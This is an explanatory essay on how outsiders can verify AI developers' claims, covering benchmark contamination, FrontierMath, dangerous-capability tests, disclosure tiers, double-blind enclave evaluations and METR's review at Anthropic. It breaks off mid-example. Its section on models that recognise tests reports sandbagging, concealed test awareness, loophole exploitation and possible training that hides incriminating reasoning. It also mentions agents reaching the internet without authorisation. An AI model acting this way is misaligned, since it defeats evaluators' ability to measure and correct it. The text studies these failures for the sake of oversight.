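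Outsiders can instead compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff, the date of the newest material in its training data. A sharp drop on the newer questions suggests that the model had memorised some of the older ones. But the newer questions may simply be harder, and the six problems on an olympiad paper are too few to rule out chance. A model that solves 80% of olympiad problems without contamination would still solve three or fewer of the six about 10% of the time. The cutoff may also be unknown. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) could find no public cutoff for two of the five commercial models they tested in *Uncovering the Tells*.

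Rewriting the questions is a better test of memorised wording. If a model solves a problem but fails when someone changes the names and numbers, it had probably memorised the original. The rewriter has to keep the difficulty the same, which isn't easy when a problem depends on a special property of one number. Passing the test doesn't prove that a model hadn't seen the questions, because Singh's models kept their advantage after rewording.

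Test authors can also put a hidden marker, a long random string, in every file that contains their questions. Honest developers can then remove any document containing the string. Outsiders can give a finished model the first half of the string and see whether it produces the rest, which it is very unlikely to do by chance. The marker fails when people copy the questions without it, and *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that new tests quickly spread to forums and other datasets. A dishonest developer can also delete the marker and keep the questions. Markers are of little use for an olympiad because students and coaches retype the problems online within hours.

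Statistical tests look for signs of memorised text in the model's behaviour. In the version by Lau and colleagues, an auditor gives the model the beginning of a passage, records the next word it predicts, then repeats this with extracts from similar passages placed in front. The extracts usually improve predictions on unfamiliar text but tend to disrupt the recall of memorised text. The contamination score is the share of changed predictions that went from right to wrong. In one example, a memorised patent had 11 changes for the worse and two for the better, a score of 0.85. A new patent had one for the worse and ten for the better, a score of 0.09.

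On 11 open models with known training data, the test was right about 95% of the time in scoring a collection the model had trained on higher than one it hadn't. It worked much less well on commercial models. Two Claude models usually replied as assistants instead of continuing the text, which made their results unreliable. For models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the test found no clear difference between older collections and text from 2026. The researchers think the test becomes less sensitive as models improve, because a model that already predicts nearly every word correctly has few predictions left to change. They also say such tests alone can't prove that a developer used particular data.

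Other tests need the probabilities that a model assigns to each word, which companies increasingly withhold. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites evidence that even these probabilities often differ too little between seen and unseen text to be useful. An outside test that finds no sign of contamination is therefore weak evidence that a leading model hadn't seen the questions.

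### FrontierMath and o3

In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems. Fortune (2025) reported that earlier models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had solved less than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved more than 25%. Readers could easily have taken this for an independent test, because an outside organisation had produced the problems and kept them off the internet.

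However, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned, paid for and owned 300 of the problems. OpenAI had access to the questions and solutions for all but a reserve set of 50, for which it would receive only the questions.

The contract required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before disclosing OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI asked for permission before the November announcement but received it only in time for the announcement of o3. It then disclosed the partnership, but not that OpenAI owned the problems or had access to them. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known that an AI company was paying. Epoch AI published the terms in January 2025, after criticism on the forum LessWrong. According to The Decoder, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted that the organization should have pushed harder for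 transparency from the start.

Epoch AI said in its reply to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the FrontierMath problems. It added that OpenAI employees had publicly called the collection "strongly held out". Outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI had kept the agreement. A promise not to train on the problems also doesn't rule out other uses. A company could test twenty versions of a model on them and release the one with the best score, or look at which problems its model fails and buy training data on those topics. There is no evidence that OpenAI did either.

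According to Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, Epoch AI itself tested the released version of o3 and published the result on 18 April 2025. The model solved about 10% of the problems. Luck is unlikely to explain the gap between 10% and 25%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists 290 private problems in the February 2025 edition. A model with a true success rate of 25% would solve about 72 of them on average, with a standard error of about seven, so a score of 29 would be almost six standard errors too low.

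The model and the problem set had also changed between the two tests. According to Candid.Technology, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said that the company had optimised the released model for cost and general usefulness, so it wasn't the model used in the December demonstration. Epoch AI had used an updated set of problems, which may have been harder for o3.

OpenAI had also used more computing power. Dataconomy reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, attributed the 25% to "aggressive test-time compute settings". OpenAI's published results also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's 10%. Extra attempts could easily account for a gap this large, since three independent attempts, with a perfect judge to choose among them, would raise a 10% success rate to 27%.

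Contamination doesn't explain the gap well on its own. OpenAI probably had the solutions to most of the problems in Epoch AI's test as well. If training on those solutions had produced the 25%, the released model should also have done well, unless OpenAI had not trained it on them. Large differences between testers are common anyway. Reuel and colleagues found differences above their 5% threshold in just over half of the cases where several organisations had reported the same measurement.

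The reserve problems could have provided better evidence. If a model solved 25% of the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI held but only 10% of the 50 in reserve, the difference would be about three standard errors. But Epoch AI was still finalising the reserve set in January 2025, so it couldn't have used the full set to check the December score at the time.

The dispute damaged OpenAI's credibility even without proof of contamination. When OpenAI announced its olympiad result that July, *OpenAI Model Wins Gold at International Mathematical Olympiad* (Jackson, 2025) cited o3's lower score as a reason for caution. Contamination was less of a concern for the olympiad result, because the problems were new and OpenAI had not commissioned them.

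### What the remedies cost

Fresh questions offer the best protection against memorised answers, but they are hard to produce and soon stop being fresh. The proctored exam that Wohnig and colleagues propose would need a constant supply of them. Epoch AI says on its *FrontierMath* page on open problems that problems take a lot of work to create and that each solution effectively reduces the collection by one. It charges for the programs that check answers to these problems, and promises to give every organisation access on the same terms.

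Unsolved problems have no answer key to leak. Epoch AI tests models on unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with one attempt per problem and a budget of $300 and 72 hours. People and AI systems have since solved 17 of them. As of 29 October 2026, all published training cutoffs for the tested models were earlier than the first of those solutions. This rules out training on the known solutions, but an overlooked older paper could still contain the key idea. Open problems also can't show how a model compares with students, because no student has taken the same test.

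An outsider can reuse a reserve set for longer if it keeps the questions and answers secret. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping one or both private to reduce contamination. Withholding only the answers is weaker, because a developer with the questions can hire mathematicians to solve them. Withholding the questions works only until the first test, because the test sends them to the developer's computers unless the outsider uses a double-blind evaluation.

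Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. If the problems had been public, mathematicians would probably have found many of these errors sooner. Both of o3's scores came from versions before the update. Errors in an answer key can still help expose contamination, because a model that repeatedly gives the key's unusual wrong answers has probably seen it.

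Published overlap reports don't use up any questions, and searching for matching text takes fairly little computing. Searching by meaning takes more. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight high-end graphics processors to convert 260 gigabytes of text for such a search, and searching all of Olmo 3's training data could take up to a hundred times as long. Developers may also object that the results reveal what they trained on.

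For an olympiad, a developer could publish only the passage in its training data that most resembles each of the six problems. Mathematicians could then judge whether any passage gave away the main idea of a solution. Readers would still have to trust the developer to publish the closest passages it had found, unless an outside auditor ran the search.

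## Why claims about dangerous capabilities are harder to verify

A developer that trains its model on olympiad questions inflates the model's score. On a test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, the same developer may prefer a score that is too low, because a low score lets it release the model with fewer restrictions. It will then claim that the model cannot do something, or that it falls below a threshold. Publishing the model's answers doesn't settle such a claim, because even if a thousand answers are wrong, somebody else might have got a right one from the same model.

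### What failures can show

A single success disproves the claim that a model cannot do something dangerous, but ruling out a 1% success rate at the usual 95% confidence level takes 299 failures in a row. An attacker with a 1% chance on each attempt who makes 300 attempts will succeed at least once 95% of the time, so evaluators have to try about as often as the attacker would. This applies most directly to hacking, where an attacker knows at once that an attempt has worked. It applies less directly to growing a virus, because someone with 300 different sets of instructions can't easily tell which is right.

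The test set-up can matter more than the number of attempts. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports its tests of the model, includes a task in which a model has to make code run faster. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, made the code 190 times faster with standard scaffolding and 427 times faster with an experimental version. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speed-up with eight hours of skilled work and a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours. Changing the scaffolding therefore took the same model from below the eight-hour mark to above the 40-hour mark.

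A model may also score badly because it refuses to answer, and someone who gets around the refusals then has access to an ability that the test missed. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that a model can look less dangerous than it is if its developer reports only results with the safeguards switched on. In its biological tests of Mythos Preview, Anthropic included a version without those safeguards, gave it tools, rewrote prompts after studying its failures, and reported the highest automated scores across several versions. Reporting the highest of several scores makes a model look better in a contest, but it is the cautious choice when a developer claims that a model's abilities fall below a danger threshold.

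A finding that models cannot do something can also go out of date within weeks. UK AISI uses two simulated computer networks to test whether models can carry out long attacks. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to take over one of them completely, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that no model had completed the other network until May, when a newer version of Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. A summary of *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), AISI's April account, adds that performance was still improving at the largest budget tested, 100 million tokens. The April scores were therefore not an upper limit even for the version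 that AISI tested.

### Models that recognise a test

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, and either the people who run a model or the model itself can do it. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests by giving its diesel cars software that recognised a test and cut emissions until it ended. Volkswagen's engineers had to write that software, but an AI model might learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it.

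The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reported that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities "could go undetected before deployment". Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* later reported that in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested but didn't write this in its reasoning. Anthropic's researchers found this with tools that examine a model's internal activity, which outsiders usually can't use. Details of the test environment can also reveal who is running the test. In an experiment by UK AISI, an AI agent in a sealed environment identified the institute by name, despite the staff's initial precautions.

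A model that recognises a test isn't necessarily hiding an ability. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes repeating some behavioural tests on Mythos Preview while suppressing its internal signs of test awareness. The model became modestly more likely to cooperate with harmful requests, but its tendency to deceive changed little. These tests measured how the model tends to behave, not the most it can do.

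There is less evidence of deliberate underperformance (sandbagging), though there is some. In one transcript, Mythos Preview had several unfairly good submissions to a research task and deliberately chose a lower-scoring one to look less suspicious. It also did worse than the older Opus 4.6 at guarding a password and at performing an action at a specified low rate. Anthropic thought sandbagging was an unlikely explanation but couldn't rule it out. It thought so partly because scores on related tests had risen plausibly from one model to the next, and it doubted that a model could fake a result that fit the trend. That argument gets weaker as companies publish more scores, because the scores may end up in later models' training data.

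Anthropic also relied on having seen no sign of such a plan in the model's written reasoning. But a technical error had let the training process reward or penalise that reasoning in 8% of training episodes, which could teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts. An outsider with only the final scores could not have weighed any of this evidence.

### Tests without a human scale

An olympiad medal is meaningful because hundreds of students take the same exam. There is no such contest for planning biological attacks, and the usual concern is how much a model would help a person rather than how well it would do alone. Evaluators therefore run uplift trials, which compare how people perform with and without the model.

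In one of Anthropic's trials, biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol for a virus. Graders looked for 18 errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 participants who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, against 6.6 for the ten who had used Opus 4.6. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. It chose that threshold itself, and readers cannot judge whether it is the right one or whether 4.3 is reassuring. The groups were also small, and Anthropic notes that some differences between its trials may reflect different conditions.

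Some tests do compare models with people. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, gave Mythos Preview a sequence-design task that 57 skilled people had attempted since 2018. The model's average was in the top quarter but below the best person's. On a set of virology questions with images, the model scored 57% and experts averaged 22%. But a model that answers questions better than an expert may still be unable to guide a beginner through months of laboratory work.

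A developer can avoid this problem by not claiming that its model lacks the dangerous capability. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Similarly, Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had crossed the threshold for known weapons, and applied the safeguards anyway. Outsiders then need to know whether the safeguards work, which is easier to challenge with tests.

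### The case for secrecy

The evidence that would let outsiders check a claim may itself be dangerous, and it can't be withdrawn once it is online. Publishing an olympiad proof harms nobody, but a correct answer to a question about weapons, or the marking scheme for it, is useful to anyone who wants to build a weapon. Logs of a successful attack show others how to repeat it. Even the model's failures can help an attacker by showing which steps it gets wrong and where to seek other advice.

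ISED, Canada's federal department for innovation and industry, accepts these arguments, although it wants openness to be the default. Its *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to withhold hazardous questions, ways to bypass safeguards, and a large part of any test that developers could train on if it were published. Evaluators can instead describe how they wrote and validated the questions, and perhaps write a few harmless examples. They can share the withheld material with governments or other vetted bodies.

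AI companies make similar distinctions about what to disclose and to whom. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, proposes that companies publish the main findings and limitations of biological safety studies, share full threat models only within trusted networks, and disclose a model's specific weaknesses privately.

These are good reasons to keep some evidence from the public, but a company can also use them to hide an embarrassing result. SecureBio, which writes and runs biological tests, sensibly bars developers from redacting its results to conceal performance or unfavourable findings. If SecureBio itself redacts anything, it says whether the missing material affects its conclusions. Readers still have to trust SecureBio, but not the company selling the model.

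### What STREAM asks developers to report

Much of what readers need isn't hazardous at all. McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It asks developers to cover six subjects:

- the threat that the test is relevant to, the result that would establish or rule out a dangerous ability, and an example question
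- the number of questions, and how people or models marked the answers
- the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the elicitation
- the scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs
- the human comparison, or the reason for not having one
- the conclusion, what evidence would overturn it, and whether the developer registered that in advance

If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement. STREAM rates only how a test is reported, so a developer could meet every requirement while describing a bad test.

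In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out in spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and were among the most detailed at the time. Together, they met 16 of 23 criteria, if a criterion counts as met when any report met it at least partly. Individual tests met far fewer. The best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and the best-documented test in each of the other two reports met 11.

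The missing items included full details of elicitation and a statement of what would overturn the conclusion. A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability depends heavily on both. Readers need the elicitation details to tell how hard the developer tried to draw out the capability, and a developer that hasn't said in advance what would overturn its conclusion can explain away any high score after seeing it.

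A smaller omission in the o3 report changed the meaning of a result. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress. It had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. When SecureBio later required both models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier version had probably reached their ceiling, so the improvement didn't show.

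Outside evaluators' reports also leave gaps. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports by developers and third parties from 0 to 2 on several subjects. The reports averaged 0.35 for describing the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 for describing how the evaluators were chosen and paid. A reader of a typical report therefore couldn't tell whether the evaluators had tested a version without safeguards, or how much time they had to find a success.

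### Three tiers of disclosure

STREAM doesn't specify how much to discount a claim when its evidence stays secret. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose a rule for this in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*. They argue that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, already expects code and data for ordinary results, while the most consequential safety claims are often the least reproducible, which they call an "evidential inversion". They rate standard image-recognition results as highly reproducible and conclusions about systemic risk as close to irreproducible. These ratings are largely their own judgement, though they also cite a transparency index on which AI companies averaged 40 out of 100.

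Suppose the laboratory in our invented gold-medal example now claims, "Our model falls below the level at which it could help a biology graduate make a dangerous virus." The laboratory had set the threshold at the experts' average of 40%, and it tested the model on 200 secret questions. The model got 62 right, or 31%. The 95% interval runs from about 25% to 37%, so luck in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the result. The table shows what would follow under each tier.

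| Tier | Who can examine the evidence | What the laboratory can claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1, public | Anyone, using the questions, scoring rules and exact model version | The model is below the threshold on this test |
| 2, controlled | A confidential panel, which publishes its assessment | The same, with the panel's reservations |
| 3, restricted | Nobody outside the laboratory | The model scored 31% on an internal test, as background only |

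The verification tier determines how much a reader may conclude from the same 31% score. Tier 1 is unsuitable if the questions contain useful information about weapons. Under Tier 2, the panel might discover that the laboratory tested the model without web search, and approve the claim only for a model without web search. If the laboratory refuses even confidential review, it may still report the score but may not use it to argue that the model is below the threshold or safe to release.

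The company may well be right about its model, but readers who can't learn anything about the test, even through someone they trust, have only its word. The weaker wording makes that clear, though one could object that it punishes a company for being careful with its most hazardous tests.

A more serious practical limit is that the proposal applies to papers submitted to NeurIPS, while companies usually make their dangerous-capability claims in system cards on their own websites. Its first confidential panel would also handle at most five papers per cycle. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies still want the legitimacy of peer review, but Anthropic didn't need peer review to release Mythos Preview. Journalists and governments could apply the same tiers to a system card without waiting for a conference.

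### Claude Mythos Preview as a test case

Vishwarupe and colleagues use Mythos Preview as their example because so much about it is public. They say key sections of its risk report remain redacted, the tests rely substantially on internal methods, and outsiders can't reproduce the safety-relevant claims. This criticism is only partly fair, because Anthropic made very different kinds of claims.

Anthropic's most prominent claim about Mythos Preview concerned a dangerous capability. The company announced that the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser (Anthropic, 2026). The companies and volunteers who maintain that software can check each one. Anthropic posted hash commitments for some flaws not yet public so it can later prove what it had found (Artificial Intelligence Pulse, 2026). AISI's tests gave independent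 support, although the test networks had no active defenders.

Anthropic also claimed that the model was not close to doubling the speed of AI progress. Its formal tests were no longer useful for checking this, because the model beat the top human thresholds on all the research tasks Anthropic had once used to rule out such an ability. Anthropic based the claim mainly on a senior official's judgement, drawn from the company's daily use of the model, that it couldn't replace research staff. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the scaffolding.

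The company's measurements showed its models improving faster than before. It attributed this to human research and called its interviews with the people involved its most direct evidence. It also wrote that these interviews were the evidence "we are least able to substantiate publicly" because the details were sensitive, but it gave outside reviewers more information.

Vishwarupe and colleagues are right about this claim. But outsiders could check much more of the hacking claim, which was also highly consequential, since it led Anthropic to withhold the model from general release. The difference has less to do with the claims' importance than with whether Anthropic was claiming that the model had an ability or lacked one. Anthropic could show people a vulnerability, but it had nothing comparable to show that the model lacked an ability.

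The complaint about redactions is somewhat overstated. Anthropic says it removed "some text" from the risk report because the text could help people misuse AI or was commercially sensitive. For example, a footnote in the discussion of earlier models marks material removed to protect intellectual property, but the surrounding argument is still readable. Employees could read the full text, and Anthropic promised to share it with some outside reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate.

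In March 2026 METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and published its review. METR received five passages that the public version left out, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. This precedent is close to what Tier 2 requires.

Controlled review can also help a company find what it missed. In 2026 Anthropic searched its records for cybersecurity tests in which its models had unintended internet access, but missed a set of transcripts. It found them in August while gathering material to share with METR, and they revealed a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to examine more closely. No outside panel could read that many, so even a reviewer with full access has to rely on software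 to choose what to read.

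## Which safeguards are feasible for dangerous-capability claims

An olympiad's organisers can publish the questions, answers and marking scheme after the contest, but people who test whether a model can help with a biological weapon may never be able to publish any of these. These testers have to use the contest safeguards in private or find other evidence that is safe to show.

### Five safeguards from contests

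A proctor at an olympiad makes sure that nobody helps the model. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the developer may prefer a low score, so the proctor also has to make sure that nobody has weakened the model. She needs to know which version is running, whether its safeguards are on, and whether the surrounding software stops too early. UK AISI and other outside evaluators already run their own tests on leading models. These tests need to be confidential because anyone who watches a successful attack learns how to carry it out. The evaluators also usually send their questions to computers they can't inspect, so a company could answer with a weaker model than the one it plans to sell.

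Developers can openly disclose how much computing power a test used, because an attacker learns nothing about weapons from the number of tokens, hours and attempts. A company in a contest may want to hide how much computing power it used, but when a company claims its model can't do something, the concern is that it may have tested the model with too little. Suppose that a model completes 2% of simulated attacks with a budget of 1 million tokens, 5% with 10 million and 11% with 100 million. The success rate is still roughly doubling with each tenfold increase, so 11% isn't a ceiling, and an attacker may be able to afford the next increase. Readers can see this only if the developer reports all three results.

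Contamination also has a different effect on dangerous-capability claims. Leaked questions usually make a model look more capable, which is at worst a false alarm if the developer is trying to show that the model is harmless. But a developer that knows the questions can train the model to refuse or fail them while leaving the underlying ability intact. Evaluators therefore have to hide the questions from the developer as well as from the public. They have mostly relied on contracts and on the developer's promise not to record what they send. In a double-blind evaluation, hardware enforces part of that promise by hiding the questions from the developer, and it also hides the model's weights from the evaluator. This has worked in a pilot with a small model. Searching the training data for the questions remains awkward, because one side would have to show its secret material to the other or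 to a third party.

Blind grading for dangerous-capability claims needs little change, except that graders must keep the material confidential. In an uplift trial, a vetted biologist can grade laboratory protocols without knowing which participants used the model. Hacking tests don't need blind graders if a computer checks whether the attack reached its target.

A developer can publicly register most of a test plan, including the model version, the number of runs, the budgets and the threshold. It can put the hazardous questions in a separate file, publish the file's hash and give the file to a government institute. Publishing the hash alone isn't enough, because the developer could avoid showing that it kept to the plan by never releasing the file.

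| Safeguard | Status | What evaluators can do now | What they can't yet do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proctoring | Works only under confidentiality | Let vetted outsiders run the test | Confirm which model a remote data centre is running |
| Compute disclosure | Works openly | Publish the score at each budget | Show that a larger budget would also fail |
| Contamination checks | Work only under confidentiality; double-blind tests of the largest models do not yet work | Hide questions by contract or, for a small model, with hardware | Search private training data without either side showing its material |
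| Blind grading | Works only under confidentiality | Hide from vetted markers who used the model | Let the public judge the marking scheme |
| Pre-registration | Works openly, except for hazardous details | Publish the plan and lodge the rest with a vetted body | Make an unwilling developer publish a bad result |

### The double-blind test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

An evaluator who tests a model through a company's API reveals her questions to the company. She could avoid this by running the model on her own computers, but the company would have to give her the model's weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark.

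On 27 August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a way around this for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Google DeepMind worked with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes independent AI audits. AVERI used questions from MLCommons' AILuminate safety test. The non-profit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated the two sides.

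The test took place in a secure enclave, hardware that runs agreed code on encrypted data the machine's operator can't read. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in memory, so a technician who removed the memory would find only scrambled data.

The evaluator also needs to check what the software will do with her questions once they are inside the enclave, which she can't do through encryption alone. The chip therefore produces an attestation, a signed report with a hash of each layer of software, from the operating system to the testing program. She compares these hashes with those of software that she, or somebody she trusts, has inspected and rebuilt from public source code. She also sends the enclave a random number that must appear in the report, so the operator can't reuse a report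 from an earlier session that ran the approved software.

A double-blind evaluation then works as follows.

1. One side rents the enclave and starts it with the agreed software. That side can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
2. Both sides request the attestation and check it.
3. Each side submits its code. It may black out trade secrets if an automatic check confirms that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
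4. Both sides read and approve the code. The enclave runs nothing until it has both approvals.
5. The model's weights and the questions enter through encrypted connections.
6. The model answers the questions inside the enclave, and the results go to whoever the two sides agreed should receive them.
7. The enclave shuts down and destroys its memory key.

In the pilot, only AVERI could decrypt the answers, and its staff graded them. No model had processed the questions before. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a second evaluation of the same model with its own secret questions. Google could see neither evaluator's questions nor the model's responses. This would help considerably in a biological test, because the questions could be reused and any dangerous answers would stay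 with the evaluator. But a developer that can't see the answers can't challenge grading mistakes.

In a 2024 trial, Anthropic and UK AISI ran GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, on five rows of a public biology dataset, so there was nothing secret to protect. The 2026 pilot was the first to protect two organisations' real secrets, but it fell short of the design in several ways.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is small enough to fit on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such processors, with encrypted connections between them. Trask and colleagues name this as their next step. They don't expect the computing itself to take much longer, citing measurements by the chipmaker Nvidia that showed a slowdown below 5%. Most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review.

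AVERI also had to accept some code on trust. Google's software for running Gemini contains proprietary components, and replacing them all with open ones would have taken too much engineering work. As a result, Trask and colleagues write, "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". An evaluator relies on the list of approved code to ensure that hidden code can't copy her questions to the outside, so AVERI had weaker assurance for these components.

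Another weakness is that Google ran parts of the verification chain itself. An enclave normally protects a user unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer collude, but here the cloud company was also the developer AVERI wanted to hide its questions from. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report. Outsiders could read the source code of the enclave's operating system, but they couldn't rebuild an identical copy because each build uses private signing keys. Using another company's cloud and an independent verification service would remove Google from both roles, but it would then have to trust a competitor's computers with its encrypted weights.

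*Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, a newsletter, reports that AVERI gave Google a confidential assessment and that nobody published a safety score, so the public did not learn how Gemini had performed. The questions tested whether the model would produce harmful content on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, rather than what it was capable of. To support a claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability, evaluators would have to put a version without safeguards into the enclave.

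Even a perfect enclave can't show that customers get the model the evaluator tested. The company could load one set of weights into the enclave and sell access to another. It could publish a hash of the tested weights, but outsiders would need attestation from the company's commercial service to check that the service runs those weights.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

An enclave suits a test with fixed questions, but it is much less useful for checking whether AI is speeding up a company's own research, because the evidence is spread across internal benchmarks, staffing records and employees' experience. Anthropic said in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was not close to doubling the speed of AI progress, and that its best evidence for this was hard to publish. That autumn it let METR examine the question from inside the company.

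Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR devoted the equivalent of two to three full-time staff to the work between 12 August and 29 October. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

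METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Its main measurement, based on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, gave 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

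Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same access might have reached a different figure.

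The agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information, but it protected readers by letting METR disclose that there were redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. If Anthropic had been able to hide the redactions, the published report could have looked complete.

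METR's access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was slightly under two, which it thought was more likely an overestimate than an underestimate, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators.

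The two versions don't strictly contradict each other, but a reader of the public one would have thought Anthropic was more confident than it was. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

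Pre-registration would have helped, but only if the plan fixed the measurement as well as the threshold. When reasonable analyses give results from 1.1 to 2.9, a company that chooses its analysis after seeing the data can report a figure above or below two. Anthropic could have specified in advance the benchmarks, the comparison period and how it would treat other developers' models, then reported the results of alternative analyses beside the main result.

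METR has shown that it will disagree with a company that gives it access. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. It criticised the staff survey behind that conclusion for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Publishing such criticism is good evidence that an evaluator is independent, though a company may respond by granting less access next time.

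A company can also limit a review by agreeing its scope beforehand. In August 2026, three METR researchers published an investigation into an intrusion by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that the researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. But the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen during training and how OpenAI could address it. Readers need to know about such exclusions as much as about redactions, because they can't tell from a report what evidence the reviewers never asked for.

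### Proving a result without revealing the method

Some claims need neither an enclave nor a confidential panel, because the result is easy to check and doesn't reveal the method. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but recovering them from the product can take years. If an outsider publishes a product of several hundred digits and a laboratory replies with the two primes, anyone can multiply them to check the answer without seeing the laboratory's algorithm.

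An outsider has to choose the number to be factored, because the laboratory could otherwise multiply two primes it already knew and claim to have found them by factoring. No real system should rely on the number for security, since publishing its factors would break that system.

Sometimes the answer to a challenge is dangerous to reveal. Cryptographers deal with this through zero-knowledge proofs, which show that someone knows a secret without disclosing it. As a small example, suppose the challenge is to factor 77. An outsider squares a secret number, 32, divides by 77 and publishes the remainder, 23. She asks the laboratory for any number whose square also leaves a remainder of 23. The laboratory factors 77 and uses the factors to find 10, whose square is 100, or 77 + 23. With numbers of realistic size, finding such a number is as hard as factoring the challenge number.

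If the laboratory simply replied "10", the outsider could subtract it from 32 to get 22, which shares the factor 11 with 77. She would have the factors too. The laboratory can avoid this by proving that it knows such a number:

1. It picks a random number, say 6, and publishes the remainder of 6², which is 36.
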